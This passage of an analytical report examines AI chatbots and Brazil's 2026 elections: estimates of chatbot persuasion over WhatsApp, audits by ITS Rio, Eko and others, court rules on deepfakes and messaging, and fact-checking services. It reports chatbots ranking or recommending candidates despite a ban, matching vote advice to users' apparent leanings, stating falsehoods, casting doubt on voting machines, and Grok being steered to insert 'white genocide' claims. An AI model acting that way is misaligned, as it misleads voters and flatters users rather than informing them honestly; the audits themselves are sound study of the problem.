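Based on experiments, a reasonable range for the switching rate is 1% to 10% for candidates, although a shift of a few points on an attitude scale does not translate directly into votes. The share of voters who hold a conversation is the least certain term and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. This range is wide because the main persuasion experiments recruited people to talk and did not measure how many voters would answer an unsolicited political chatbot on WhatsApp.

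Data on ordinary chatbot use suggest that few people seek such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, for the last week of September 2026, when midterm elections were approaching. About 0.51% of conversations with Claude in the United States concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom to vote for. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who ask at least once during a campaign must be higher. An unsolicited phone message might also start conversations that people would not have started themselves.

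People who reply to a campaign's chatbot are unlikely to be typical voters. Committed supporters may want to chat and opponents to argue, while undecided voters with little interest in politics may not reply. If so, a campaign could get a high reply rate and still change few votes.

If the conversations take place a month before the election and 40% of the effect remains on election day, the 600 votes fall further, to 240. A campaign would keep more of the effect by waiting until the last days, but contacting 1,000,000 people would take about two weeks at 75,000 messages a day, the highest rate that one bulk sender advertised in 2018.

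About 2.2 million voters would have had to switch to reverse Lula's 2026 victory. In an electorate of around 150 million, if 3 in 100 voters who talked with a chatbot switched, about half of them would have had to hold a conversation. If 10 in 100 switched, about 15% would have been enough. Small elections are not automatically easier, because there are also fewer voters to contact. In a town of 10,000 voters, the rates in the first example yield six votes.

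A conversation with a chatbot is about one and a half times as persuasive as an ordinary message, so it wins more votes only if the number of people willing to talk is more than two thirds of the number who would read the message. Many people will glance at a 200-word text, but far fewer will talk to a chatbot for nine minutes. Most campaigns on WhatsApp will therefore probably still win more votes per person contacted with ordinary messages, unless the chatbot is already part of an app that voters open for other reasons.

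### Chatbots inside WhatsApp

Since October 2024, WhatsApp users in Brazil have had access to such a chatbot, Meta AI, which they can open within the app or call into a group by typing its name. Because users start the conversation, the assistant needs no phone list or risky sending accounts. Meta receives what users send to the assistant, whereas encryption hides their private chats from the company.

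Other companies' access to WhatsApp has been less certain. In October 2025 WhatsApp announced that from 15 January 2026 it would no longer let AI companies offer general-purpose assistants through its business platform. Shops and banks could still use AI to answer their own customers. The companies behind Luzia and Zapia, two assistants with many Latin American users, complained to Cade, Brazil's competition authority. In January 2026 Cade began investigating whether Meta was using WhatsApp to favour its own assistant, and ordered the company to suspend the new terms in the meantime. WhatsApp then exempted Brazilian numbers from the ban.

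The competition case also affects elections. If Meta AI is the only general assistant on WhatsApp, one company's decisions determine what users hear when they ask an assistant there about the candidates. Open access would let voters choose among assistants, but it would also give political chatbots more chances to pass as ordinary ones.

### What chatbots told Brazilian voters

The electoral court's rules for 2026 forbid AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even if a user asks. Justice Cármen Lúcia, then the court's president, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). Several organisations then tested the chatbots.

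The most regular test was ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), by a technology research institute in Rio de Janeiro. Its researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and asked each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or governor, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. They then recorded how often the answers ranked or favoured candidates:

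| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The March round came before the rule and the May and July rounds after it, so the chatbots appear not to have complied with it. Meta AI accounts for the whole rise between March and May, though, and the average for the other chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The early percentages also rest on about 11 answers per chatbot, so DeepSeek's fall from 73% to 36% is a difference of only four answers. The July round covered governors' races in all 27 states and the presidency, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026), so its average is not directly comparable with the earlier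 ones. For questions about the presidency alone, the July average was 81%.

ITS Rio also defined ranking broadly. In July its definition covered answers that declared a favourite and answers that named only a few candidates without explaining the choice. Claude, for example, began every answer about the best candidate by declining to give an opinion, then described the candidates in an order that the researchers counted as a ranking. A list of the leaders in the polls may influence a voter, but it is far less explicit than "vote for Lula". Some answers were much closer to advice, such as one in May in which Grok gave a "practical recommendation" that singled out Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor, for his record on violence.

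The change in Meta AI matters most for WhatsApp. In March it refused to discuss which candidate was best. In early April Meta replaced the underlying model, and by May every answer ITS Rio tested contained a ranking. The researchers think the new model may explain the change. Some of the answers included a section on "what the networks say", drawn from Instagram and Facebook posts. Supporters who flood those platforms with posts, whether or not they use AI to write them, could influence what the assistant tells someone who never sees the posts.

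Outright factual errors were rare in the first two rounds, at about 4% of answers. In March, Perplexity generated a false statement that Brazil would not hold a presidential election in 2026. The errors in May, such as listing a politician under a former party, were less obvious.

Eko, an international organisation that campaigns on corporate conduct, tested how chatbots answer when given information about a voter. Between 24 June and 1 July, it created three profiles with different political leanings and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. In most cases the chatbots recommended a vote that matched the profile, according to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026). Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative profile and Lula to the progressive one. Such answers break the court's rule, but they probably strengthen existing preferences more than they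 change votes.

Eko also found serious errors. Meta AI stated that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor imprisoned over the attempted coup. It also claimed that a congressional inquiry had confirmed payments linking Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, although the inquiry had closed months before their relationship became public. The two errors favoured opposite sides. Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that the newspaper Correio Braziliense then ran its own test and found differences between the platforms.

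Later audits were larger. In one, described in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026), chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok suggested candidates. The audit covered 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers, or about 11 answers per conversation, so unlike ITS Rio's single questions, it could capture what happens when a voter keeps asking after an initial refusal.

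The electoral court's disinformation unit was less concerned, telling prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked for recommendations. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this with a study of eight chatbots that mostly got election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. That doubt matters more than most factual errors because many Brazilians already believed false claims about the machines.

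Researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute, found that chatbots named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, notes that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led many polls, and either fact could explain the order.

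### Deliberate persuasion and bad answers

The persuasion experiments tested chatbots instructed to change people's minds, whereas the Brazilian audits tested ordinary assistants. None of the findings described here shows that a company tried to help a candidate. An outdated model, a poor source or a tendency to agree with the user can each produce a slanted answer. The effects measured in the experiments are therefore not evidence that Meta AI moved voters by ten points.

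Unintended errors can matter because so many people use the same model. A false rumour on WhatsApp has to spread from chat to chat, whereas a mistake in a popular assistant can reach everyone who asks the relevant question on the same day. A consistent error, such as unjustified doubt about voting machines, would matter more than errors in different directions, which may largely cancel out.

Chatbots can also be steered deliberately. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. Velez and colleagues point out that even subtle steering has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can find it by asking the same questions regularly. ITS Rio did this in Brazil and recorded the change in Meta AI's answers, which shows that the method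 works for public assistants. The method does not explain why answers changed, and outsiders cannot use it to monitor a private chatbot that a campaign runs from an ordinary WhatsApp number.

### Reasons to expect large or small effects

Chatbots are more persuasive than most of the studies above suggest, because the models keep improving. In a separate survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared earlier models from four companies, and Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that the Claude Sonnet family tends to be the most persuasive. Voters may also grow used to asking an assistant about everything, including politics. If a fifth of an electorate discussed its vote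 with the same few chatbots, the share of voters who hold such conversations would no longer be the main limit on the chatbots' influence, and a small consistent slant could decide a close election.

However, better arguments do not make people more willing to listen. Velez and colleagues paid people to use an assistant every week, chose a subject that came up easily, and redesigned the home page to make it come up more often, but they still moved opinion very little. They also cite a review of 49 field experiments in which ordinary campaign contact had little persuasive effect in general elections. A chatbot on WhatsApp would face the same indifferent voters, as well as account bans and people's suspicion of strangers.

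The evidence suggests that unsolicited political chatbots on WhatsApp would have small effects for now. Few people would probably reply, and those who did would often have made up their minds already. Coordinated AI-run accounts that first won a group's trust might be more persuasive, but no experiment described here has tested this. Assistants that voters choose to consult deserve more concern because the voters start the conversation themselves. The influence of these assistants depends on how many people ask them about politics, which the companies can measure from their own records. Anthropic has published such figures for the United States. Comparable figures from Meta for WhatsApp users in Brazil would narrow the estimates more than another survey experiment would.

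## Court orders, election rules and the limits of encryption

Brazil forbids mass messaging in campaigns, deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, and chatbots that recommend a vote. To enforce any of these bans, a judge has to find out what someone published and who was responsible. Anyone can look up a public Facebook post, but when the messages are in a private WhatsApp chat, the judge needs a participant to hand them over or investigators to find evidence elsewhere, such as in bank or phone records.

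### A deputy loses his seat

On 28 October 2021, the TSE dismissed the suits over mass messaging in 2018. The same day, it voted six to one to strip Fernando Francischini, a state deputy from Paraná, of his seat and bar him from running for office for eight years. On election day in 2018, Francischini had claimed in a live Facebook broadcast that voting machines were rigged against Bolsonaro. The video drew more than six million views.

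Salomão was the lead judge in both cases, and the difference in evidence explains much of the difference in outcome. The court had a recording of everything Francischini said and a count of how many people had seen it. It didn't have the text of the 2018 WhatsApp messages or know how many people they had reached.

The Francischini case established that politicians can lose their seat for unfounded attacks on the voting system that benefit a candidate and lead voters to believe in fraud, according to a presentation by Brazil's electoral prosecutors, the Ministério Público Eleitoral. Supreme Court justice Kassio Nunes Marques suspended the decision in June 2022, but a panel of the court restored it on 7 June.

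The principle applies whether a person or a machine wrote the false claim, and it can also cover messaging apps. Under a separate TSE resolution of March 2026, using messaging services to spread falsehoods for or against a candidate counts as misuse of the media, and so does unlawful AI content. A candidate who sends a false video to 1,000 supporters therefore risks losing office if one of them gives it to prosecutors. That penalty doesn't affect anonymous supporters who send the same video, because they hold no office.

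### The order to suspend Telegram

Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Telegram suspended throughout Brazil on 17 March 2022. The company had no representative in the country and had not obeyed several court orders, including one to delete a post in which Jair Bolsonaro linked to a confidential police inquiry. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and blamed missed emails.

Within three days Telegram deleted the post and appointed a representative. It also promised to monitor Brazil's 100 most popular channels every day, label false posts, and bar people it had removed for disinformation from opening new channels. Telegram said these 100 channels accounted for 95% of views of public posts in Brazil, so a small team could monitor most of the public posts people saw. Moraes lifted the order on 20 March, before it had taken effect.

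The threat worked because Telegram could do what the court wanted. In 2016 Brazilian judges twice blocked WhatsApp for failing to hand over messages in criminal cases. WhatsApp replied that it did not have them, and higher courts lifted each block within about a day. Penalties cannot make a company hand over messages it cannot read, and a block also cuts off millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Moraes nevertheless carried out such a threat against X, which was blocked in Brazil from 30 August to 8 October 2024, a period that included the first round of the municipal elections.

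### Two hours to remove a post

On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, the TSE gave itself powers to act faster. Once notified by the court, platforms had two hours to remove false content about the electoral process, or one hour around election day. They faced fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each further hour. Moraes, then the TSE's president, could extend a full-court decision to identical copies elsewhere without a new lawsuit, and could suspend accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation.

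These orders identify a post by its web address. A YouTube video or a post in a public Telegram channel has one, but a message in a private WhatsApp chat does not, so the court cannot identify it in such an order.

Even on open platforms, the deadline covers only the last stage of the process. Suppose a false video circulates for 36 hours before anyone complains, and a judge takes another 12 hours to decide. The video stays up for 72 hours in total if the platform has a 24-hour deadline, and for 50 if the deadline is two hours. The shorter deadline helps, but most of the images that spread between Brazilian WhatsApp groups in 2018 disappeared in less than 50 hours.

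### Platform liability and private messages

Until 2025, platforms in Brazil were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court changed this by eight votes to three. A platform can now be liable for most unlawful content if it ignores a notice from a user, though liability for defamation still requires a court order. For paid advertisements and posts spread by networks of bots, the court presumes the platform is liable even without a notice. For the most serious content, such as incitement to a coup, platforms must take preventive measures and are liable for systemic failures.

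The court kept the old rule for messaging apps where they carry "interpersonal communications", because the constitution protects the secrecy of correspondence. A user's complaint about a false video in a family chat therefore does not make WhatsApp liable for it. A channel with half a million followers is hard to describe as interpersonal. A Telegram group with 200,000 members could be classified either way, and the ruling sets no size at which a conversation becomes a broadcast.

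The ruling also left electoral law and the TSE's own rules in place. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) says the relationship between those rules and the Supreme Court's decision is one of the points that still need clarification.

### Why orders to WhatsApp name accounts

WhatsApp cannot read private messages, so a court can ask it to act only on accounts. WhatsApp needs the full phone number, including the country and area codes, to suspend an account. The court can look up the number's operator and order it to identify the subscriber.

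This works against bulk senders, because every recipient can see the sender's number, but it works badly for a message forwarded from person to person. A woman who complains about a fake recording can give the court only the number of the cousin who sent it to her. Banning the cousin leaves the recording on everyone else's phone and does not identify its author. To find the author, investigators would have to persuade one person after another to name the previous sender. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, they would trace a message back through five forwards about 3% of the time.

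AI changes little about enforcement on messaging apps. A court can order a ban on a bulk sender without proof that software wrote the messages, and after five forwards, an AI recording is as hard to trace to its author as any other message.

Courts have more options with WhatsApp channels than with encrypted chats, because channels have web addresses and WhatsApp can read their posts. By 22 October 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had a record 804 actions before it, and campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels had become one of its main challenges, alongside deepfakes, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final* (2026).

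### The proposal to trace forwarded messages

In June 2020, Brazil's Senate passed a disinformation bill meant to help identify who had written a message. It would have required messaging companies to keep records for three months on any message that more than five users sent to groups or lists within 15 days. The records would have shown who forwarded the message, when they did so, and how many people received it, but not what it said. Only a judge could have ordered access, and companies would have had to destroy records of messages that reached fewer than 1,000 people.

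Supporters saw this as a narrow measure that left the text of messages private. The main objection was that WhatsApp could not know in advance which messages would reach 1,000 people, so it would have had to log forwards of ordinary messages too and delete most of the records later. Only around 1% of the messages that volunteers in Brazil and India donated to researchers were "frequently forwarded". If a similar share had met the bill's definition, WhatsApp would have logged about 100 messages for each one whose record it had to keep.

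Such a log can expose people even if it doesn't contain the text of their messages. Anyone who has a copy of a message and access to the records can find out who passed it on, whether it is a false rumour or a leaked document about police corruption. The first person in the log may not be the author, since people often save a video from TikTok and post it on WhatsApp. A court could end up prosecuting the person who first posted the video on WhatsApp instead of the person who made it.

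AI would have made the measure easier to evade. If a sender has a language model write 10,000 versions of a rumour and sends each to 500 people, the rumour reaches five million recipients while every version stays below the threshold of 1,000. Tracing works best on messages that many people forward unchanged, and these are more likely to come from enthusiastic members of the public than from a careful operator.

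A later version of the bill in the Chamber of Deputies dropped the general duty to log forwards. The Chamber took the bill off its agenda in May 2023 without voting on it.

### The rules on AI

The core rules date from February 2024, when the court approved the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024):

- Campaigns must disclose, explicitly and prominently, that AI made or altered an image or sound, and name the technology. Audio needs a notice at the start, and a still image needs a visible mark. Routine retouching, logos and the usual montages of candidates with supporters need no label.
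- Campaigns may use labelled chatbots and avatars, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.
- Nobody may use fabricated or manipulated content in campaign material to spread plainly untrue or decontextualised facts that could harm the fairness of the election.
- Nobody may use synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate. The person's permission makes no difference. The resolution calls this a "deep fake".
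- A candidate who breaks either of the last two rules can lose the candidacy or the office.

Under the resolution, lower judges must also follow the TSE's earlier decisions on false claims about the voting process when someone has edited or reworded a copy to avoid automatic detection. This is a sensible answer to AI rewording because judges must compare what the items claim, but someone still has to find the new version.

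The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added to these rules in March. From 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The ban is narrower than the "total blackout on synthetic content" described in The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*. It would cover a video like the fake Macri announcement in Buenos Aires, but not the AI-generated voters on TikTok, who were neither candidates nor public figures.

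The advantage of the window is that a platform only has to decide whether AI made a video and whether the video is new, rather than whether it is false, which can take days. The first two questions are still not easy to answer for a file that has already lost its metadata.

The 2026 resolution also places new duties on companies. Platforms that sell political advertising must give advertisers a field for declaring AI use. All platforms must give candidates and parties a way to report violations, and must draw up a compliance plan with measurable targets. They share liability if they fail to remove unlabelled or prohibited AI content immediately, or if they leave up close copies of posts that they know a court has ordered removed. The resolution also bans chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates, a rule that audits suggest companies often broke. It forbids companies to let their AI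 systems create sexual images of candidates.

When manipulation is too hard for the accuser to prove, a judge may now require the person responsible for the content to prove that it is lawful, by explaining how and at which stages they used AI and showing that the information is true. This helps the victim of a good deepfake, but it could also help a politician who was secretly recorded. A newspaper that receives a genuine recording through WhatsApp may have no original file and no idea who made it. If the politician claims that AI imitated his voice, the newspaper could have to prove that it didn't. Boselli and colleagues also list this shift in the burden of proof as a risk of the resolution.

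For messaging apps, the most important provision is an exemption. Messages that a person sends "consensually", either privately or in restricted groups, fall outside the campaign propaganda rules. The effect depends on who sends the same unlabelled AI video:

| Sender and destination | Position under the rules |
|---|---|
| A candidate posts it on Instagram | The labelling rule applies |
| A supporter forwards it to a family group | Exempt |
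| A firm sends it to 10,000 strangers | Not exempt, and banned as mass messaging |
| A supporter posts it in a group that anyone can join by link | Unclear |

The last row matters because public groups connect campaigns to private chats. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at the Catholic university PUC São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the text makes messaging environments seem immune to electoral rules.

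### What counts as a deepfake

The 2024 definition covered more than most people would call a deepfake. Read literally, it even banned Bruno Reis's AI videos of himself dancing to his campaign song. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that the rules treat similar cases inconsistently, because generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video. A campaign could therefore label a video as synthetic content and believe it was permitted, while its opponent called the same video a banned deepfake.

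The TSE at first interpreted the ban strictly. During the 2024 campaign for mayor of Fortaleza, Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. His lawyers called it crude and plainly humorous. In May 2026, the TSE unanimously upheld a fine of R$15,000 in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), holding that the ban applies whether or not a video could mislead anyone.

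Less than four months later, the court narrowed the ban. At the convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, his party had shown an AI-generated video of his father, Jair Bolsonaro, who was in prison, endorsing him. Lula's coalition asked the TSE to act against the video as an illegal deepfake and early campaigning. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) reports that the court refused by four votes to three on 1 September. It ruled that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording. By five votes to two, it also limited the ban to electoral propaganda. Streaming a party convention online does not automatically make it propaganda.

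AP (2026) connects the five-to-two vote with the definition itself, but the accounts agree that realism is required. Coura (2026) also reports this test in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, on the legal news site JOTA.

Whether a video looks realistic is a separate question from whether it deceives people. Everyone at the convention presumably knew that Jair Bolsonaro was in prison and had not recorded the video, yet it could still look like a genuine recording. A crude fake might fail the realism test even if it fools a hurried viewer on a small phone screen, although a copy that WhatsApp has compressed might pass.

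Three of the four judges in the September majority had joined the unanimous decision against Leitão in May. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote that decision, dissented in September. Campaigns faced a strict reading of the ban until five weeks before the first round and a looser one afterwards. The September ruling stood to affect more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

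The new definition still includes fictitious people, which matters for characters such as "Dona Maria". Dias (2026), in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation*, describes her as an elderly Black woman who rails against Lula on Instagram. An Uber driver, Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, made her with Google's AI tools for about $4 a video, and one video had over eight million views. Many commenters seem to have thought she was real. She probably meets the test of realism, but a court would also have to decide whether her videos are electoral propaganda, which Santos denies. Three parties in Lula's coalition sued in April to have her accounts suspended.

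### Enforcement in 2026

Brazilian courts used the rules often. The Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a study that found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% increase in 2026. The increase is partly due to the election schedule, because Brazil had a general election in 2026 and no regular elections in 2025. An OECD incident monitor summary, *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image*, describes an order to remove an AI image that falsely linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro. The court treated the image as disinformation. The specific deepfake ban covers only audio and video, so a still image is prohibited only if it breaks another rule.

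Courts can deal with only a small part of what campaigns post. One monitoring group counted more than 400 AI items a day from politicians and their supporters. At that rate, they would have posted about 27,000 between the start of the official campaign on 16 August and 22 October. If each of the 804 actions before the TSE had concerned a different AI item, the court would have considered only one in 34. Most of those items may have been legal, and many of the actions had nothing to do with AI, but enforcement still has to be very selective.

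Some cases also concern posts that few voters saw. In August 2026 the TSE dealt with a complaint about an allegedly unlabelled AI video attacking the Bolsonaro family. The video had 30,600 views, about one for every 5,000 registered voters.

The labelling rule seems to have had limited effect, since 54% of the AI posts that VigIA had found by the eve of the runoff carried no label. Not every missing label was a violation, because the duty falls on those responsible for electoral propaganda and many posts came from ordinary users. The fines, which the law sets at R$5,000 to R$30,000 for this kind of online propaganda, may also be too small to matter. Leitão won the Fortaleza runoff by less than one percentage point, and the TSE's final decision on his R$15,000 fine came 18 months later. Loss of office is a much stronger deterrent, but judges will be reluctant to overturn an election over a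 video whose effect on voters they cannot measure.

### Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and Chile

Brazil's detailed bans are unusual in the region. According to a comparison by the Ministério Público Eleitoral, Argentina relies on fact-checking and voluntary pacts with parties and platforms. Mexico has no specific advance rules and removes content under older laws on defamation and political violence against women. Colombia has set up monitoring committees and applies its data protection law to targeted messages. Chile's electoral authority, Servel, audits what campaigns spend on bots and AI. Brito (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e eleições*, calls the regional picture fragmented and still at an early stage.

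The older laws can be enough to order a removal. The electoral tribunal in Buenos Aires ordered X to take down the fake Macri video without rules as detailed as Brazil's. The tribunal had too little time, and a more detailed law would not have solved that problem unless X had acted without waiting for an order. Chile's approach has an advantage for messaging apps, because an auditor can find an invoice for automated accounts without reading any messages. But it will miss undeclared spending, such as the alleged purchases of mass messages in Brazil in 2018.

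### The dispute over free expression

Critics of the TSE object that it writes the campaign rules, can enforce them on its own initiative, and then judges the disputes. They also object to vague terms such as "gravely decontextualised", which could describe much ordinary political argument. In October 2022 the prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, challenged the new removal powers as censorship. That same month the TSE voted four to three to stop the company Brasil Paralelo from releasing a documentary about the stabbing of Jair Bolsonaro until after the runoff.

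Moraes drew further criticism in May 2023, when he ordered Telegram to delete a message opposing the disinformation bill that it had sent to its Brazilian users. Telegram's claims about the bill were exaggerated, but the company was arguing against a law that would regulate it. Dias notes that Elon Musk and the Trump administration have accused Moraes of censorship.

Civil-society groups that support regulation worry instead that liability for leaving posts up gives platforms a reason to delete anything doubtful, since they usually face no penalty for removing lawful posts. Brito warns that rules based only on bans and punishment can become tools of censorship. Boselli and colleagues welcome a 2026 rule that requires platforms to tell users why they removed certain posts and to let them appeal, but they read it as covering only paid promotion of a few kinds of content.

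The court's main reply is that the election timetable requires it to act quickly. A justice quoted in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) argues that Brazilian law lets the TSE adjust technical rules faster than Congress could. The Supreme Court upheld the October 2022 powers within days, before the runoff. The TSE also points to safeguards. According to its July 2026 announcement, people can check what it has removed and why in a public repository of its rulings on electoral disinformation. Nunes Marques, who drafted the 2026 changes, told the court that they were not a package of measures to threaten and punish candidates. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that the judges also protected spontaneous political expression in universities and schools before the campaign, to avoid repeating past censorship.

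The argument from speed is strong for a fake recording released on the eve of a vote, because a correction after the count is useless. It is much weaker for a documentary, which viewers can discuss and opponents can answer. The 2026 changes seem to reflect part of this difference, since the strictest ban applies for only a few days, but they leave open who should check a court that makes its own rules.

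### Rules that work without seeing the content

How well a rule works against AI content in private chats depends on what the court has to find out first:

| Tool | What the court needs to know | Use against a private WhatsApp chat |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from office | Who was responsible and what they spread | Works if a participant supplies the message |
| Fast removal order | The post's web address | None |
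| Account ban | The phone number | Stops the account but leaves existing copies |
| Labels, deepfake ban and 72-hour window | That AI made the content | Consensual private messages are exempt |
| Ban on AI recommendations | What a chatbot answers | Anyone can test Meta AI, but not a campaign's hidden chatbot |
| Limits on campaign payments | Who paid whom | Works without access to messages |

The tools that depend on a number, a payment or a named politician carry over to AI almost unchanged, and they do not require anyone to prove that a recording is synthetic. The newer AI rules are mainly useful on open platforms, where they can still reduce what reaches private chats. If a platform removes a deepfake in its first hour, fewer people can save it and send it on WhatsApp, but copies already saved on phones remain.

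Payment rules may be the most underused tool. In 2026 the TSE banned campaigns from running contests that pay people to spread political clips, a practice that had become common in 2024. A bank transfer to a contest winner is evidence of payment regardless of whether the clips are real or AI-made, or whether people post them on TikTok or in WhatsApp groups. The TSE declined to request bank records in the case about the 2018 election.

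## Fact-checking services and voter education

Encryption prevents courts and companies from removing a rumour from a family chat, but family members can still check it. Fact-checkers and election authorities therefore run WhatsApp accounts that answer questions and send corrections. Other projects try to teach voters to recognise false content themselves. Both approaches depend on voters choosing to take part.

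### Services in Mexico, Brazil and Argentina

Mexico's Verificado 2018 brought together more than 90 partners from the media, universities and civil society, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Verificado 2018*. The news site Animal Político led it with AJ+ Español and Pop-Up Newsroom. *Verificado 2018 fact-checks information on WhatsApp* (Owen, 2018) describes the project's attempt to reach people in closed chats. *Verificado Mexico 2018. Disinformation and fact-checking on electoral campaign* (2019) analysed the 3,116 tweets the project published during the three-month campaign, about 34 a day, but tweets don't show how many WhatsApp users received a correction.

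In Brazil, Comprova's tipline did similar work in 2018. WhatsApp ran its own campaign that year, "Share Facts. Not Rumors", which Daniels said was designed to reach 50 million Brazilians. That figure was a target, and changing what people forward is much harder than reaching them with a slogan.

The TSE's WhatsApp chatbot has had far more users than any tipline. In 2020, its first year, it exchanged 20 million messages with almost a million people, according to company figures in Brasil de Fato (2022). In 2022, the court advertised it on national radio and television for 97 days. The TSE's *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação no Âmbito da Justiça Eleitoral* reports 6.2 million users and about 177 million messages that year. About 4.75 million of those users agreed to receive notifications, so the court could send them corrections without waiting for them to ask a question.

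The chatbot drew on the work of nine fact-checking organisations. The TSE also collected this work on a web page called Fato ou Boato ("fact or rumour"). Argentina's electoral chamber worked with Meta on a similar WhatsApp assistant, Vot-A. According to El Cronista's *Meta se involucra en la campaña contra la desinformación*, Vot-A tells people where to vote and which documents to bring, and lets them report incidents. Such a service can correct a false rumour about voting hours, but not one about a candidate.

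### How much they reach

The TSE chatbot's 6.2 million users amounted to about 4% of Brazil's voters, and many of them wanted practical help. Even in the part reserved for fact-checks, which received a tiny fraction of the chatbot's traffic, Hale and colleagues found 3,084 messages about voter ID, 1,997 about justifying a missed vote and 1,762 about polling places. The three independent tiplines reached roughly one voter in 10,000 in the same election, mostly people who already had doubts.

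Fact-checkers also cover only a small part of what people send them. From the start of the 2022 campaign to the day of the runoff, the TSE's page published 127 articles, fewer than two a day. Over a similar period, users of the tiplines and the chatbot submitted 8,389 different videos, or 66 for each article. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many videos were not false, one article can cover several, and the page dealt only with attacks on the electoral system. But it also leaves out rumours that nobody submitted.

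### Corrections that failed in Brazil

A correction that reaches a voter may still not change their mind. Batista Pereira, Bueno and colleagues tested this in *Fake News, Fact Checking, and Partisanship*, using a survey conducted in Minas Gerais, Brazil, from 4 to 6 October 2018, just before the first round of the presidential election. Interviewers visited 2,236 people, read false rumours aloud and showed the pictures that had circulated with them. One rumour was that a British magazine had named Lula the world's most corrupt president, and another was that Pope Francis had called fighting hunger Lula's biggest crime. The interviewers told a randomly chosen group that a fact-checking website had found each rumour false, and gave the others no correction.

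The correction had no detectable effect. Partisan loyalty doesn't seem to explain this, because the correction also failed among people without a party and for rumours about celebrities. The sample was fairly large, and the formula used earlier for the WhatsApp experiments would give a margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely.

But the correction was very short and gave no website or evidence, whereas a fact-check usually shows the original photograph or explains where the claim came from. Longer corrections have worked elsewhere in the region. Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment in which 22 fact-checks reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for more than two weeks. The Brazilian result is therefore good evidence against simply telling people that a story is false, but weaker evidence against explaining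 why.

Fact-checkers in Brazil also risk appearing partisan. Batista Pereira and colleagues cite a count of 123 rumours that three agencies had corrected by two days before the 2018 runoff. Of these, 104 attacked the PT and 19 attacked Bolsonaro. Even if that split fairly reflects what was circulating, a Bolsonaro supporter who sees mostly corrections that help the PT may conclude that the agencies favour it.

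### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, also called prebunking, prepares people to resist falsehoods before they encounter them. It usually combines a warning that someone may try to mislead them, a weakened example of the deception, and the facts or skills needed to resist it. A voter might learn that rumour-mongers often put false captions on real photographs, and how to search for the original picture. The voter can then apply the lesson to photographs that no fact-checker has seen.

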